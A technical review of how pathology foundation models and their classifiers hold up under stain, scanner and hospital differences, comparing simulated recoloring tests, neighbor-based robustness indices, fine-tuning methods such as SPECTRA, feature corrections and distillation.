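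Foote, Asif and colleagues (2022), in *REET*, released a toolbox for testing and training pathology models under simulated stain changes. Its tests search for the most harmful change within a size limit, as worst-case stain training does, but don't change the network's weights. Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, used the toolbox to test twelve foundation models, each with a simple classifier on top, on four collections of patches. They raised the limit step by step and averaged the AUC over all the steps. The averages were roughly 0.6 to 0.75 for stain changes, 0.4 to 0.6 for noise, brightness and compression, and 0.8 to 1.0 for blur, rotation, cropping and zoom.

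Each kind of change has its own maximum strength, and there is no basis for treating the maximum for stain as equivalent to the maximum for blur, so the results do not show that stain matters less than noise and more than blur. The comparison is also uneven because the toolbox follows gradients for noise and stain but tries random settings for changes such as rotation and cropping, and random trials are less likely to find the worst case.

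The search also picks a separate stain change for each patch, so it can lighten a tumor patch and darken a healthy one from the same slide. Real staining would not do this, so the test exaggerates the risk from stain variation.

### Recoloring toward measured stains

Schoenpflug and colleagues wanted test stains that correspond to something a laboratory could measure. Their protocol works as follows:

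1. Choose reference stains. They measured the stain vectors and dye strengths in PLISM, the collection of tissue stained and scanned in many combinations, and picked four extremes.
2. Measure each test slide. They took ten small tiles per slide, estimated the stain vectors and dye strengths with a Macenko-style method, and used the medians.
3. Recolor every slide to each of the four references and run the classifier on all the versions.
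4. Compute the AUC for the original slides and for each recolored set. The robustness score is the highest of the five AUCs minus the lowest, so a smaller score means a steadier model.

Dye strength here means the 95th percentile of a dye's amount, roughly the level in a strongly stained part of the tissue. Two of the conditions change only the strength, and two change only the stain vectors:

| Condition | Target |
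|---|---|
| Pale | Hematoxylin 0.68, eosin 0.63 |
| Dark | Hematoxylin 3.22, eosin 2.02 |
| Distinct dye colors | Stain vectors 15.9 degrees apart |
| Similar dye colors | Stain vectors 5.0 degrees apart |

With Ruifrok and Johnston's hematoxylin vector, a nucleus at the pale target would be light lavender, (164, 158, 209), and one at the dark target deep navy, (31, 27, 100). The effect of the angle is easiest to see with equal amounts of the two dyes. At 1.0 of each, their vectors make hematoxylin (133, 127, 191) and eosin bright pink, (238, 95, 228). If the eosin vector is turned to within 5 degrees of the hematoxylin vector, eosin becomes (142, 119, 194), almost the same purple as hematoxylin. A classifier then has to distinguish nuclei from their surroundings mainly by darkness and shape.

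Each condition also standardizes the slides by giving them all the same dye strengths or the same stain vectors. The pale condition, for example, makes the darkest slide much paler but hardly changes one that was already pale. The test therefore imitates a hospital with one consistent, unusual stain, rather than a hospital whose stain varies from day to day or a pool of slides from several hospitals.

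### How much real stains vary

The protocol is based on measurements from PLISM, where the angle between the two dyes varied more across staining protocols than across scanners (average standard deviations of 3.7 and 1.9 degrees). Dye strength varied slightly more across scanners (0.56 against 0.47 for hematoxylin, and 0.28 against 0.25 for eosin).

These figures come from the journal version of August 2026. The preprint that Schoenpflug and colleagues posted in March gives the same numbers but swaps the two causes, so the angle seems to depend mainly on the scanner and hematoxylin strength mainly on the protocol. The preprint's statement about eosin also contradicted its own figures. The journal version is consistent. Based on the corrected causes, it advises laboratories that want better separated dye colors to start with their staining protocol, which is also cheaper to change than a scanner.

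The test slides came from SurGen, a public collection of colorectal cancer slides, and varied about as much as the references. Their hematoxylin strength ranged from 0.57 to 3.10, close to the pale and dark targets. The angle between the dyes ranged from 5.1 to 23.6 degrees, well beyond the "distinct" target of 15.9 degrees. The "distinct" condition therefore makes the dye colors more alike in a slide that starts at 20 degrees. As a result, the protocol tests the similar end of the real range of angles but not the distinct end.

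Changing one property at a time makes the results easier to interpret, but real stains differ in several properties at once. The PLISM protocols designed to give distinct colors also gave weaker staining, with a median hematoxylin strength of 1.58, compared with 2.10 for the protocols with similar colors. If distinct colors help a model and weak staining hurts it, a real change of protocol could affect its performance less than either simulated change alone.

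### Results for 306 models

The classifiers in this test predict microsatellite instability (MSI) from H&E slides of colorectal cancer. Microsatellites are stretches of DNA in which a short sequence repeats many times. Their lengths change when a tumor has lost the proteins that repair copying errors, and doctors use this instability in choosing treatment. Laboratories normally find MSI by measuring DNA fragments or by staining for the repair proteins with antibodies. A classifier can estimate MSI from an ordinary slide because unstable tumors often contain more immune cells and mucus.

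Schoenpflug and colleagues trained 300 classifiers, 100 for each of three foundation models (UNI2-h, H-Optimus-1 and Virchow2), on 600 slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas. They used no stain augmentation or normalization, but varied the starting weights, the patient split and the contributing institutions to imitate the variety of models a hospital might receive. They then added six public models and tested all 306 on slides from 738 SurGen patients.

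On the original slides, the AUC ranged from 0.769 to 0.911. The robustness score ranged from 0.007 (almost no change) to 0.079. The table shows how each condition changed the AUC, in percentage points.

| Condition | Models with their best AUC here | Median change | Largest drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original slides | 65 | – | – |
| Pale | 30 | −0.50 | 4.50 |
| Dark | 127 | +0.12 | 4.36 |
| Distinct dye colors | 51 | −0.07 | 3.17 |
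| Similar dye colors | 33 | −0.57 | 7.78 |

Recoloring the slides changed most models' performance very little. The best and worst models differed by 0.142 on the original slides, nearly twice the largest change that recoloring caused in any model. But a few models did much worse on recolored slides, and the worst drop came when the two dyes had almost the same color.

Darker staining was the best condition for 127 models, even though it puts the slides at the edge of the normal range. Standardization alone cannot explain this, since the pale condition standardizes dye strength just as much and usually lowered the AUC. Darker nuclei may be easier to detect, or the training slides may have been darker than the test slides. Recoloring every slide to the test set's median strength would separate the effect of darkness from that of standardization.

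More accurate models tended to be slightly steadier under simulated stain changes. A higher robustness score means a less steady model, and Schoenpflug and colleagues report a correlation of −0.28 between accuracy and this score, which they call a weak inverse relationship. The preprint's abstract gives −0.22, but its results section gives −0.28, as do the journal version's abstract and results. A correlation of −0.28 accounts for only about 8% of the variation, which supports their conclusion that a high AUC doesn't guarantee stability. The link was stronger among the UNI2-h models (−0.51) than among the Virchow2 models (−0.36), and there was no clear link for H-Optimus-1.

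Ten models had both an AUC above 0.90 and a robustness score below 0.03. Seven used UNI2-h, two used H-Optimus-1, and one was a public model. The UNI2-h models in this group were the most robust, with scores of 0.009 to 0.013.

### Why UNI2-h and Virchow2 change places

Schoenpflug and colleagues had not expected UNI2-h and H-Optimus-1 to be more robust than Virchow2, because tests on slides from different hospitals had favored Virchow2. (The ten best models alone would be poor evidence for the new order. Entry required an AUC above 0.90, and the Virchow2 models were less accurate from the start, with a median of 0.856 against 0.881 for UNI2-h.)

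The hospital tests measure a foundation model's features without training a classifier. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) took 2,000 patches of five cancer types from five centers and found the 50 most similar patches for each. They divided the number of neighbors with the same cancer type by the number from the same center. The ratio was 1.2 for Virchow2 and 0.93 for UNI2-h, so only Virchow2's features reflected the cancer more than the center.

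A later version of this index counts only informative neighbors, which have either the same diagnosis but a different hospital, or the same hospital but a different diagnosis. The index is the share of these with the same diagnosis. In *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) report 0.806 for Virchow2 and 0.515 for UNI2-h on lymph-node patches. The comparison is shaky because only 13% of the patches had any informative neighbors with UNI2-h, and 31% with Virchow2. But Grisi and colleagues also designed a distance measure that uses every patch, and Virchow2 also did better on that, scoring 0.20 against 0.04 for UNI2-h.

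*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* reports opposite rankings of Virchow2 and UNI2-h on two tests. Virchow2 had the higher robustness index on PathoROB, a benchmark of slides from many hospitals. The other test used PLISM, and a program had to match a patch from one scan to the same piece of tissue among 256 patches from another scan. UNI2-h did better on this test, whether the scanner or the stain changed.

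| Test | What differs | UNI2-h | Virchow2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated stains, MSI classifiers | Dye color or strength | Steadier | Less steady |
| Matching tissue in PLISM | Real stain | 0.761 | 0.696 |
| Matching tissue in PLISM | Real scanner | 0.939 | 0.854 |
| Ratio of cancer type to center | Hospital | 0.93 | 1.2 |
| Neighbor index, lymph nodes | Hospital | 0.515 | 0.806 |
| Neighbor index, PathoROB average | Hospital | 0.757 | 0.861 |

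One possible explanation is that the simulated test used trained classifiers, which can learn to ignore features that are sensitive to stain. This happens to some extent. The public model among the ten best uses an older feature extractor that had done worse in robustness tests, but its developers trained the classifier on more than 13,000 patients from 16 groups. But training cannot be the whole explanation, because the matching test uses untrained features and still favors UNI2-h.

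The tasks also differ, and MSI may depend on different features than cancer type or the presence of tumor. Yajnik and colleagues' results give this some support. In their tests, which mostly involved detecting tumor in a patch, UNI2 and Virchow2 both ranked near the top under simulated changes, with no sign of a large gap between them. But the matching test involves neither MSI nor any other diagnosis, so the choice of task can't fully explain the reversal either.

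A third explanation is that hospitals differ in more than color. *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) lists biopsy technique, tissue preparation and sectioning along with staining and scanning. Virchow2 may be more robust to some of these differences. The scanner is probably not the reason, since UNI2-h was also ahead when PLISM's real scanners changed, and those differ in sharpness and color processing. The remaining candidates are fixation, section thickness and the patients themselves, which PLISM hardly varies.

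How the tests pool their images may matter as much as any of this. Suppose a foundation model represents each patch as two numbers. The first is 1 for tumor and 0 for healthy tissue, and the second is 0 at hospital A and 3 at hospital B. A classifier that uses the first number ranks the patches perfectly at either hospital. Matching patches from A to patches from B also works, because the second number differs by the same amount for every pair, so the closest match for a tumor patch from A is a tumor patch from B. But when the two hospitals' patches are pooled, a tumor patch from A lies 1 unit from A's healthy patches and 3 units from B's tumor patches. The neighbor index is then as low as it can be.

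The simulated test and the matching test both compare images within a single condition, so a shift that affects every image alike doesn't lower a model's score. It does in the hospital tests, which mix conditions. If UNI2-h's features shift more between hospitals but preserve the relative order of the tissue's details, it would come out ahead in the within-condition tests and behind in the hospital tests, which is what happened. This explanation doesn't require simulated stains to differ from real ones, and it fits every row of the table, though nobody has tested it directly.

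This would be easy to test, because Schoenpflug and colleagues already have each model's score for every slide in every condition. They could randomly assign half the patients to the pale condition and half to the dark one, then compute a single AUC across all the patients. If the UNI2-h models lost their advantage, the pooling would be the likely cause.

The choice between the two foundation models therefore depends on their use. The single-condition tests are closer to the situation of a hospital that stains and scans all its own slides. The mixed tests matter more for a company that trains one classifier on slides from many hospitals, particularly if some hospitals contribute more cancers than others. When Grisi and colleagues deliberately created such an imbalance, classifiers lost less accuracy if the foundation model did well on the team's distance measure.

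### What a simulated test can establish

Simulating a particular color change can show that it alters a particular model's results, which comparing two hospitals cannot do. It can also show which direction of change makes the results worse. If a model does worse on pale slides, the laboratory can lengthen the hematoxylin bath or reject slides below a certain stain strength. Schoenpflug and colleagues recommend that laboratories measure how stain color varies in their own routine slides over time and test models at the extremes of that range.

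A large drop in performance under a realistic stain is a good reason to distrust a model, if the recolored images look right. Recoloring is unreliable wherever the stain estimate is unreliable, such as in blood. It also exaggerates noise and compression errors when it darkens a pale slide, and the palest SurGen slide needs more than five times its original hematoxylin to reach the dark target.

A small drop in AUC is weaker evidence, because the test covers only four conditions and a model could still fail somewhere between them or when color and strength change together. The test also doesn't measure the effects of blur, section thickness or fixation. In addition, AUC doesn't show shifts in the scores, which change the share of positive cases found at a fixed threshold, as *Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification* (2026) notes. Reporting that share for each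 condition, at the threshold the hospital intends to use, would reveal the effect of these shifts without further recoloring.

It is also unclear how closely the recolored slides resemble the real ones they imitate. Researchers could test this with PLISM, which contains the same section scanned on seven machines. They could recolor one machine's image to match the stain measured on another, then have a classifier score both the recolored image and the second machine's real image. The difference between the two scores would show how much of a real scanner change the stain formula misses.

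## Pretrained pathology models and the mark of hospital and scanner

Most of the classifiers in the cross-hospital tests were trained on few slides, and training on recolored images could change any part of the network. With a frozen foundation model, a laboratory instead runs every patch through the model once, stores the resulting features, and trains only a small classifier on them.

Recoloring can do little in that last step, when the classifier is trained on the foundation model's features. If those features hardly change with the color, the recolored patch is almost a duplicate of the original. If they change a lot, the classifier can at most learn to give the affected features less weight.

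Recoloring also requires much more compute, because every recolored copy has to go through the large network. Twenty recolorings of a slide with 5,000 patches add 100,000 passes.

### Training without normalization or augmentation

In *Benchmarking Pathology Feature Extractors for Whole Slide Image Classification*, Wölflein, Ferber and colleagues (2023) tested whether stain normalization and image augmentation are still worthwhile. They did more than 10,000 training runs with 14 feature extractors, nine tasks, five datasets, three kinds of classifier and two magnifications. Each task was to predict one property of a whole slide, such as a mutation, and the test slides came from external cohorts that were not used to train either the extractor or the classifier. They focused on Macenko's method for normalization and studied 26 augmentations. Leaving out both normalization and augmentation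 did not lower performance, and the choice of feature extractor mattered most.

With an extractor trained on pathology slides, normalizing a patch moved its features mostly within the cluster for its tissue type. Normalization moved the features more when the extractor was trained on ordinary photographs. So normalization may have become unnecessary because the newer pathology extractors are already insensitive to much of what it removes.

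Wölflein and colleagues limit their conclusion to whole-slide predictions. These pool thousands of patches, while a mitosis detector has to classify each cell separately. The extractors they tested also predate most of the models that laboratories use today.

Later results mostly agree, at least on how well a classifier ranks slides. Schoenpflug and colleagues also trained their classifiers without normalization or augmentation, and the classifiers mostly kept their AUC under simulated stain changes. But Thiringer and colleagues' rescans showed that many yes-or-no answers can change even when AUC stays stable.

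Color variation may still be useful in training. Foundation models commonly learn by producing similar features for altered copies of the same image, and the alterations often include color changes. Some of the recoloring may therefore have moved from classifier training to pretraining.

### Counting neighbors

The neighbor index from the hospital tests is called the robustness index. It belongs to PathoROB, whose patches come from 34 medical centers. Among the k most similar patches from other slides, two kinds are informative:

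- SO: same diagnosis, other hospital
- OS: other diagnosis, same hospital

The two counts, added up over all patches, give

index = SO / (SO + OS)

Other neighbors don't count, because they can't show whether the diagnosis or the hospital made the patches similar.

Suppose a tumor patch from hospital A has 11 neighbors: six tumor patches from A, three tumor patches from other hospitals and two healthy patches from A. The three from other hospitals give SO = 3 and the two healthy patches give OS = 2, so the index for this patch alone is 3/5, or 0.6. If a second patch contributes SO = 1 and OS = 4, the index for the two patches together is 4/10, or 0.4. A third patch whose neighbors are all tumor patches from A adds to neither count, so the index stays at 0.4.

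*Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* gives these values for the three collections in the benchmark:

| Model | TCGA (several cancers) | Camelyon (lymph nodes) | Tolkach (esophagus) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 0.822 | 0.799 | 0.954 | 0.858 |
| UNI2-h | 0.803 | 0.544 | 0.923 | 0.757 |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.619 | 0.019 | 0.768 | 0.469 |

Virchow2 did better than UNI2-h in the hospital tests, but worse with simulated stains. Most of its lead in the hospital tests comes from Camelyon, which covers only five hospitals, all Dutch. On the other two collections, the models differ by 0.02 or 0.03.

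### What grouping by hospital means for diagnosis

Phikon-v2 reached a balanced accuracy of 95% when Grisi and colleagues let each patch's nearest neighbors vote on whether it contained tumor. Its index on Camelyon was nevertheless only 0.019, which means that about one informative neighbor in fifty had the right diagnosis.

Both numbers can be right because the index leaves out most patches. With Phikon-v2, only 17% of patches have any informative neighbors among their nearest 11. The features group patches by hospital first and then, within each hospital, separate tumor from healthy tissue quite well. The index mainly describes patches near the edges of those groups.

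The features of all 20 pathology models in the comparison contain information about both the hospital and the presence of tumor. Using nearest neighbors, Grisi and colleagues identified the hospital with a balanced accuracy between 91% and essentially 100%, and the presence of tumor with a balanced accuracy between 93% and 99%. Even Virchow2's features revealed the hospital 96% of the time. A high index doesn't prove that a model is useful. A network trained on ordinary photographs scored 0.56 on Camelyon, compared with 0.52 for UNI2-h, but was clearly worse at finding tumor.

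The distance measure that Grisi and colleagues designed includes every patch. For each one, they take the mean distance to the five nearest SO patches and to the five nearest OS patches, however far away those are, and compute

margin = (d_OS − d_SO) / (d_OS + d_SO)

A positive margin means that patches with the same diagnosis from other hospitals are closer than the misleading patches. At Virchow2's median margin of 0.20, the misleading patches are 1.5 times as far away as the matching ones. At UNI2-h's median of 0.04, they are only 8% farther away. Even with Virchow2, though, 13% of patches have a margin of zero or below, compared with 37% for UNI2-h and 93% for Phikon-v2.

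The margin also helps predict how much performance a classifier loses when hospital and diagnosis are correlated in its training data. When Grisi and colleagues tested such imbalances, larger margins were associated with smaller losses, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.93 on hospitals in the training set and 0.64 to 0.85 on other hospitals. The simpler index predicted losses on hospitals in the training set about as well.

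The relation is not strict. In a smaller test with prostate biopsies from two centers, the whole-slide model MOOZY had a slightly negative median margin but lost only 6.5% of its above-chance performance on the familiar centers. PRISM, the only one of the four models with a positive median, lost 7.8%.

Grouping by hospital therefore shows how a classifier might go wrong, but a linear classifier trained on balanced data can learn to ignore the directions in feature space that separate hospitals.

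### Fine-tuning with an unpublished method

If a foundation model's features carry the mark, developers can try to remove it from those features once, for every classifier later built on them. Alexandre Filiot and colleagues did this for ten models in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, published in July 2026. The index rose for every model, and its mean rose from 0.72 to 0.87. UNI2-h went from 0.757 to 0.908 and Phikon-v2 from 0.469 to 0.806. Average performance on whole-slide tasks also improved for all ten.

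Two of the fine-tuned models have been released, but the fine-tuning method is unpublished. The paper describes neither the loss nor the training images, so readers cannot tell whether the improvement came from real rescans, artificial recoloring or both.

In their analysis, Phikon-v2's features before fine-tuning formed one cluster for the three Camelyon hospitals that share a scanner model and a separate cluster for each of the other two. Differences that seem to come from the hospital may therefore come largely from the scanner, at least in this model. After fine-tuning, the hospitals mixed and the main division was between tumor and healthy tissue, even though the fine-tuning used no data from the five hospitals.

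Filiot and colleagues also plotted another model's features for the same 225 tiles of colorectal cancer on seven scanners. Each scanner's points formed a cloud of similar shape, and the clouds mainly differed by a shift in position. This pattern could explain why UNI2-h does well within one condition and badly when a test pools several. If the shift were exactly the same for every tile, subtracting each scanner's average features would remove it.

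They argue that simple subtraction would not be enough and the network needs to change at depth. In their test, a program had to match tiles of the same tissue across scanners, using features from successive layers. The fine-tuned network reached a given level of success about eight layers earlier than the original, and its final score was 0.99 instead of 0.91. These results show where fine-tuning changed the network, but not how much subtraction would have achieved.

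### Training on matched scans and stains

*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* describes the SPECTRA method in full. It uses the real images in PLISM, where each of the 91 combinations of stain and scanner has patches from the same 16,278 locations.

In each training step, the program draws two combinations of stain and scanner and 900 locations. It takes a patch from the first combination and asks the network to find the same location among the 900 patches from the second. For location i, the basic loss is

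L = −ln [ exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) ]

where sᵢⱼ is the similarity between the features of location i in the first combination and location j in the second, on a scale where 1 means that they point in the same direction. The constant τ is 0.07. The fraction inside the brackets acts as the probability of choosing the right patch.

If the similarity is 0.9 for the right patch and 0.5 for each of the 899 others, that probability is 25% and the loss is 1.4. If training lowers the other similarities to 0.3, the probability rises to 85% and the loss falls to 0.16. A network that gave every patch the same features would have a probability of 1 in 900 and a loss of 6.8, so this trivial solution, which is a risk with an ordinary consistency loss, doesn't work here. Recognizing the scanner doesn't help either, since all 900 candidates come from the same one.

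The actual loss also reweights candidates from similar tissue, though omitting this reweighting changed the index by less than 0.01. Training keeps most of the foundation model frozen and adjusts small added matrices, which have fewer than 5% as many parameters as the model. The best versions appeared after 100 to 200 steps.

SPECTRA raised UNI2-h's index from 0.757 to 0.907, Virchow2's from 0.861 to 0.909 and Phikon-v2's from 0.470 to 0.836. The same index was also used to choose which training step to keep, so these values are somewhat too favorable. That choice can't explain gains this large, but an independent test would be better evidence.

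The tissue-matching test on PLISM uses images involving two scanners and three stains that were not used in training. UNI2-h's success rate rose from 94% to almost 100% when matching tissue across scanners, and from 76% to 91% when matching across stains.

This test is easier than it sounds, because the tissue locations are the same ones the network saw in training and an image counted as held out if either its scanner or its stain was new. The design implies that both scanners had appeared in training in 30 of the 73 scanner comparisons, where only the stain was new, and that both stains had appeared in training in 90 of the 171 stain comparisons.

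Results on tumors from another public collection are the strongest sign that SPECTRA preserved useful information. The average AUC over 38 whole-slide tasks, such as predicting mutations, rose for all seven models. For UNI2-h, it rose from 0.675 to 0.698.

But on a 32-class task with patches from The Cancer Genome Atlas, scores fell in 20 of 21 comparisons, by 5 points on average. In that collection, each code for a contributing site belongs to one institution and one type of cancer, so a classifier can use the site's mark to guess the diagnosis. The SPECTRA paper leaves open whether scores fell because SPECTRA removed this shortcut or because it removed real information about the tumors.

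### The comparison with artificial recoloring

SPECTRA comes close to a direct test of whether artificial stain changes can stand in for real ones. A direct test would keep the loss, the tissue and the number of steps the same, but replace each real second image with a recolored copy of the first. If HED jitter or worst-case stain training reached an index near 0.91, a stain formula would be enough for this purpose. If the index stayed near 0.8, the gap from 0.91 would measure what the formula misses, such as differences in sharpness and scanner software.

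The SPECTRA paper doesn't include this comparison. Its ablation experiments separately vary the weighting of similar tissue, the number of combinations per batch and the size of the added matrices. Training used no color augmentation, so the results show that real pairs work, but not that they are necessary.

SCORPION provides the closest complementary evidence. Its consistency loss used only recolored copies, and the best version removed a little over a third of the disagreement between real scanners. But that network was trained specifically to outline tissue, so the two results can't be subtracted from each other.

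### Does a higher index mean fewer errors?

THUNDER, one of the benchmarks in the SPECTRA paper, includes a dataset called "wilds", which appears to be Camelyon17-WILDS. If it keeps the usual split, the test patches come from an unseen hospital. The table compares the index on Camelyon with the F1 scores (averaged over the two classes, in percent) of a k-nearest-neighbors classifier and a linear classifier on frozen features. The arrows show the change from the original to the fine-tuned model.

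| Model | Index on Camelyon | Nearest neighbors | Linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.02 → 0.78 | 91.0 → 95.0 | 95.8 → 97.0 |
| OpenMidnight 1.1 | 0.11 → 0.86 | 93.1 → 96.0 | 98.2 → 91.6 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.48 → 0.88 | 95.0 → 96.7 | 98.3 → 98.5 |
| H-optimus-0 | 0.68 → 0.92 | 97.9 → 97.9 | 98.7 → 98.0 |
| Virchow | 0.75 → 0.91 | 97.5 → 97.2 | 97.6 → 98.4 |
| Virchow2 | 0.81 → 0.92 | 97.6 → 98.0 | 89.8 → 98.6 |

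Among the original models, the nearest-neighbor scores mostly rise with the index, but the linear scores do not. Virchow2 has the highest index and the lowest linear score, while Phikon-v2, with an index close to zero, still reaches 95.8%. This fits the idea that a linear classifier can ignore a shift between hospitals, whereas a nearest-neighbor vote depends on which samples are closest.

The two low linear scores probably come from shifted probabilities rather than missing information, because the nearest-neighbor scores for the same features are high. The calibration error, the gap between a classifier's stated probabilities and the actual frequencies, also supports this explanation. It fell from 7.1 points to below 1 after Virchow2 was fine-tuned, but rose to 6.5 for OpenMidnight as the linear score fell. Fine-tuning can thus correct the cutoff for one model and worsen it for another,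 even when the index improves for both.

In the earlier stain augmentation results, HED jitter brought a network trained from scratch to about 90% accuracy at the Camelyon17-WILDS test hospital, and CASA reached 94%. A linear classifier on the unmodified features of several foundation models reaches 98% without any recoloring in the last step, though the scores are comparable only if the split is the same. CLIP's fine-tuning results, where stain jitter added only a point, had already suggested that pretrained models benefit less from stain augmentation.

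### Resistance to attacks as a side effect

THUNDER also measures how much F1 a classifier loses when an attacker adds faint noise designed to mislead it. Fine-tuning by Filiot and colleagues reduced this loss for all ten of their models, from an average of 35 points to 26. SPECTRA also reduced the average loss for each of its seven models, for example from 31.6 to 24.9 points for UNI2-h, although its training included no attacks.

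The largest improvement, Virchow2's, is somewhat suspect. Filiot and colleagues report that its loss fell from 31.1 to 7.7 points, but only from 31.3 to 25.4 with SPECTRA. They ran the benchmark with reduced numerical precision, which can make the gradients an attack follows less reliable. Without Virchow2, their average still falls from 36 to 28 points.

Fine-tuning a network to match patches across scanners probably makes it more resistant to attack by reducing its reliance on the faintest details, which attacks use. Scanners differ in noise and sharpness as well as in color, so the network has to rely less on those details to match patches. But fine-tuning might also have moved tumor and healthy patches farther apart in feature space, so any small change would flip fewer answers. Neither paper tests these explanations against each other.

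Tomar and colleagues' nuclear masks had a similar side effect, but Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues' training on worst-case noise did not help at another hospital. Robustness to realistic, varied image differences seems to carry over to artificial ones more easily than robustness to one narrow family of artificial differences carries over to real ones. SPECTRA was trained on real differences, but it is not known whether the unpublished method was. A classifier that still loses 25 points of F1 is also far from secure.

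### Correcting the features after extraction

Laboratories that can't change the foundation model can place a small correction between it and the classifier. Carloni and colleagues did this with ScanGen, a loss for three-layer networks that transform the frozen features. The classifier had to predict whether a lung cancer has a mutation in the gene EGFR, which helps doctors choose a drug. Along with the ordinary loss for that task, training used specimens that the team had scanned on six machines. With d as the distance between transformed features, the added loss is

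(1 − α) d(same specimen, two scanners)² + α max(0, r − d(two specimens, same scanner))²

The first part pulls scans of the same specimen together. The second pushes apart scans that one scanner made of different specimens, until their distance reaches r. Only 54 specimens were used for this, which left 224 others for testing.

Carloni and colleagues measured disagreement by taking the standard deviation of each specimen's scores across the six scanners, dividing it by the size of the mean score, and averaging the results. ScanGen lowered this figure for all five foundation models, by 8% for Prov-GigaPath and by 69% for Phikon. The AUC rose by 0.01 to 0.03. The comparison classifiers had the same extra layers, trained without the ScanGen loss, so the added layers alone can't explain the difference.

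The measure is hard to interpret because it divides by the mean, and the scores can be close to zero. Scores of 0.1 and 0.3 on two scanners give a value of 0.5. Adding 2 to both scores lowers it to about 0.05, although the difference between them is unchanged. Some of the 69% could therefore reflect larger scores rather than closer agreement between scanners.

Training with three of the six scanners reduced disagreement across all six by 27%, and the benefit leveled off at five. Combinations of scanners from different manufacturers worked best, while the worst combinations most often included a pair of Aperio machines. The variety of the images seems to matter more than their number, which is also the main argument for wide color changes in stain augmentation. But ScanGen's experiments didn't include artificial recoloring.

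### Robustness lost in small copies

Foundation models are slow, so developers sometimes train a small network to imitate a large one, which is called distillation. *Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification* (November 2026) examines how distillation affects scanner robustness. The task was to distinguish dividing cells from look-alikes among 4,435 cells in breast cancer slides. The slides came from the same three scanners as in Aubreville's first measurement, with one scanner held out at a time.

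The team first adapted the large models to the task, then used them as teachers. The table gives the F1 scores of two small networks on the held-out scanner, with H-optimus-0 as the teacher.

| Training or correction | ResNet-18 | ConvNeXt-T |
|---|---|---|
| Expert labels only, no teacher | 0.711 | 0.736 |
| Distilled from the teacher | 0.725 | 0.765 |
| Distilled, then one shift of all scores | 0.762 | 0.801 |
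| Shift and new normalization statistics | 0.777 | – |
| Retrained on unlabeled images from the new scanner | 0.788 | 0.805 |
| Teacher itself | 0.814 | 0.814 |

Distillation helped ResNet-18 rank the cells better but gave it almost no gain in F1, because the cutoff from the old scanners was wrong for the new one. The team corrected this by adding one constant to all of ResNet-18's scores, chosen so that its answers agreed as well as possible with the teacher's on unlabeled images from the new scanner. This worked as well as choosing a cutoff with the correct labels, and five images were nearly enough.

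The second correction applies only to networks that rescale their internal signals with stored averages, as ResNet-18 does. It recomputes those averages on the new scanner's images, which requires no labels and no change to the learned weights. Together, the two corrections recovered more of the teacher's advantage than distillation had.

The shift depends on the teacher's predictions. It barely helped with the older model UNI as teacher, because UNI's own cutoff worked poorly on the new scanners. A simpler rule, which kept the share of positive predictions the same as on the old scanners, worked almost as well as the teacher's shift for ResNet-18. But when the share of dividing cells changed, the simpler rule gave an F1 0.06 to 0.08 lower than the teacher's shift.

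The small networks trained on 16 versions of each cell, half of them stain-augmented with HED jitter that scaled each dye by up to 15%. Even so, the ResNet-18 trained on expert labels scored only 0.635 when the Hamamatsu S360 was the new scanner. The teachers trained without color changes in this step, and one of them, H-optimus-0, scored 0.806 on the same scanner.

This is evidence against relying on mild stain jitter alone for a new scanner, though it doesn't show that jitter was useless. The distillation study has no version without jitter, so the small networks might have done even worse without it. The jitter was also less varied than usual, because training reused the same eight recolorings of each cell for 60 rounds.
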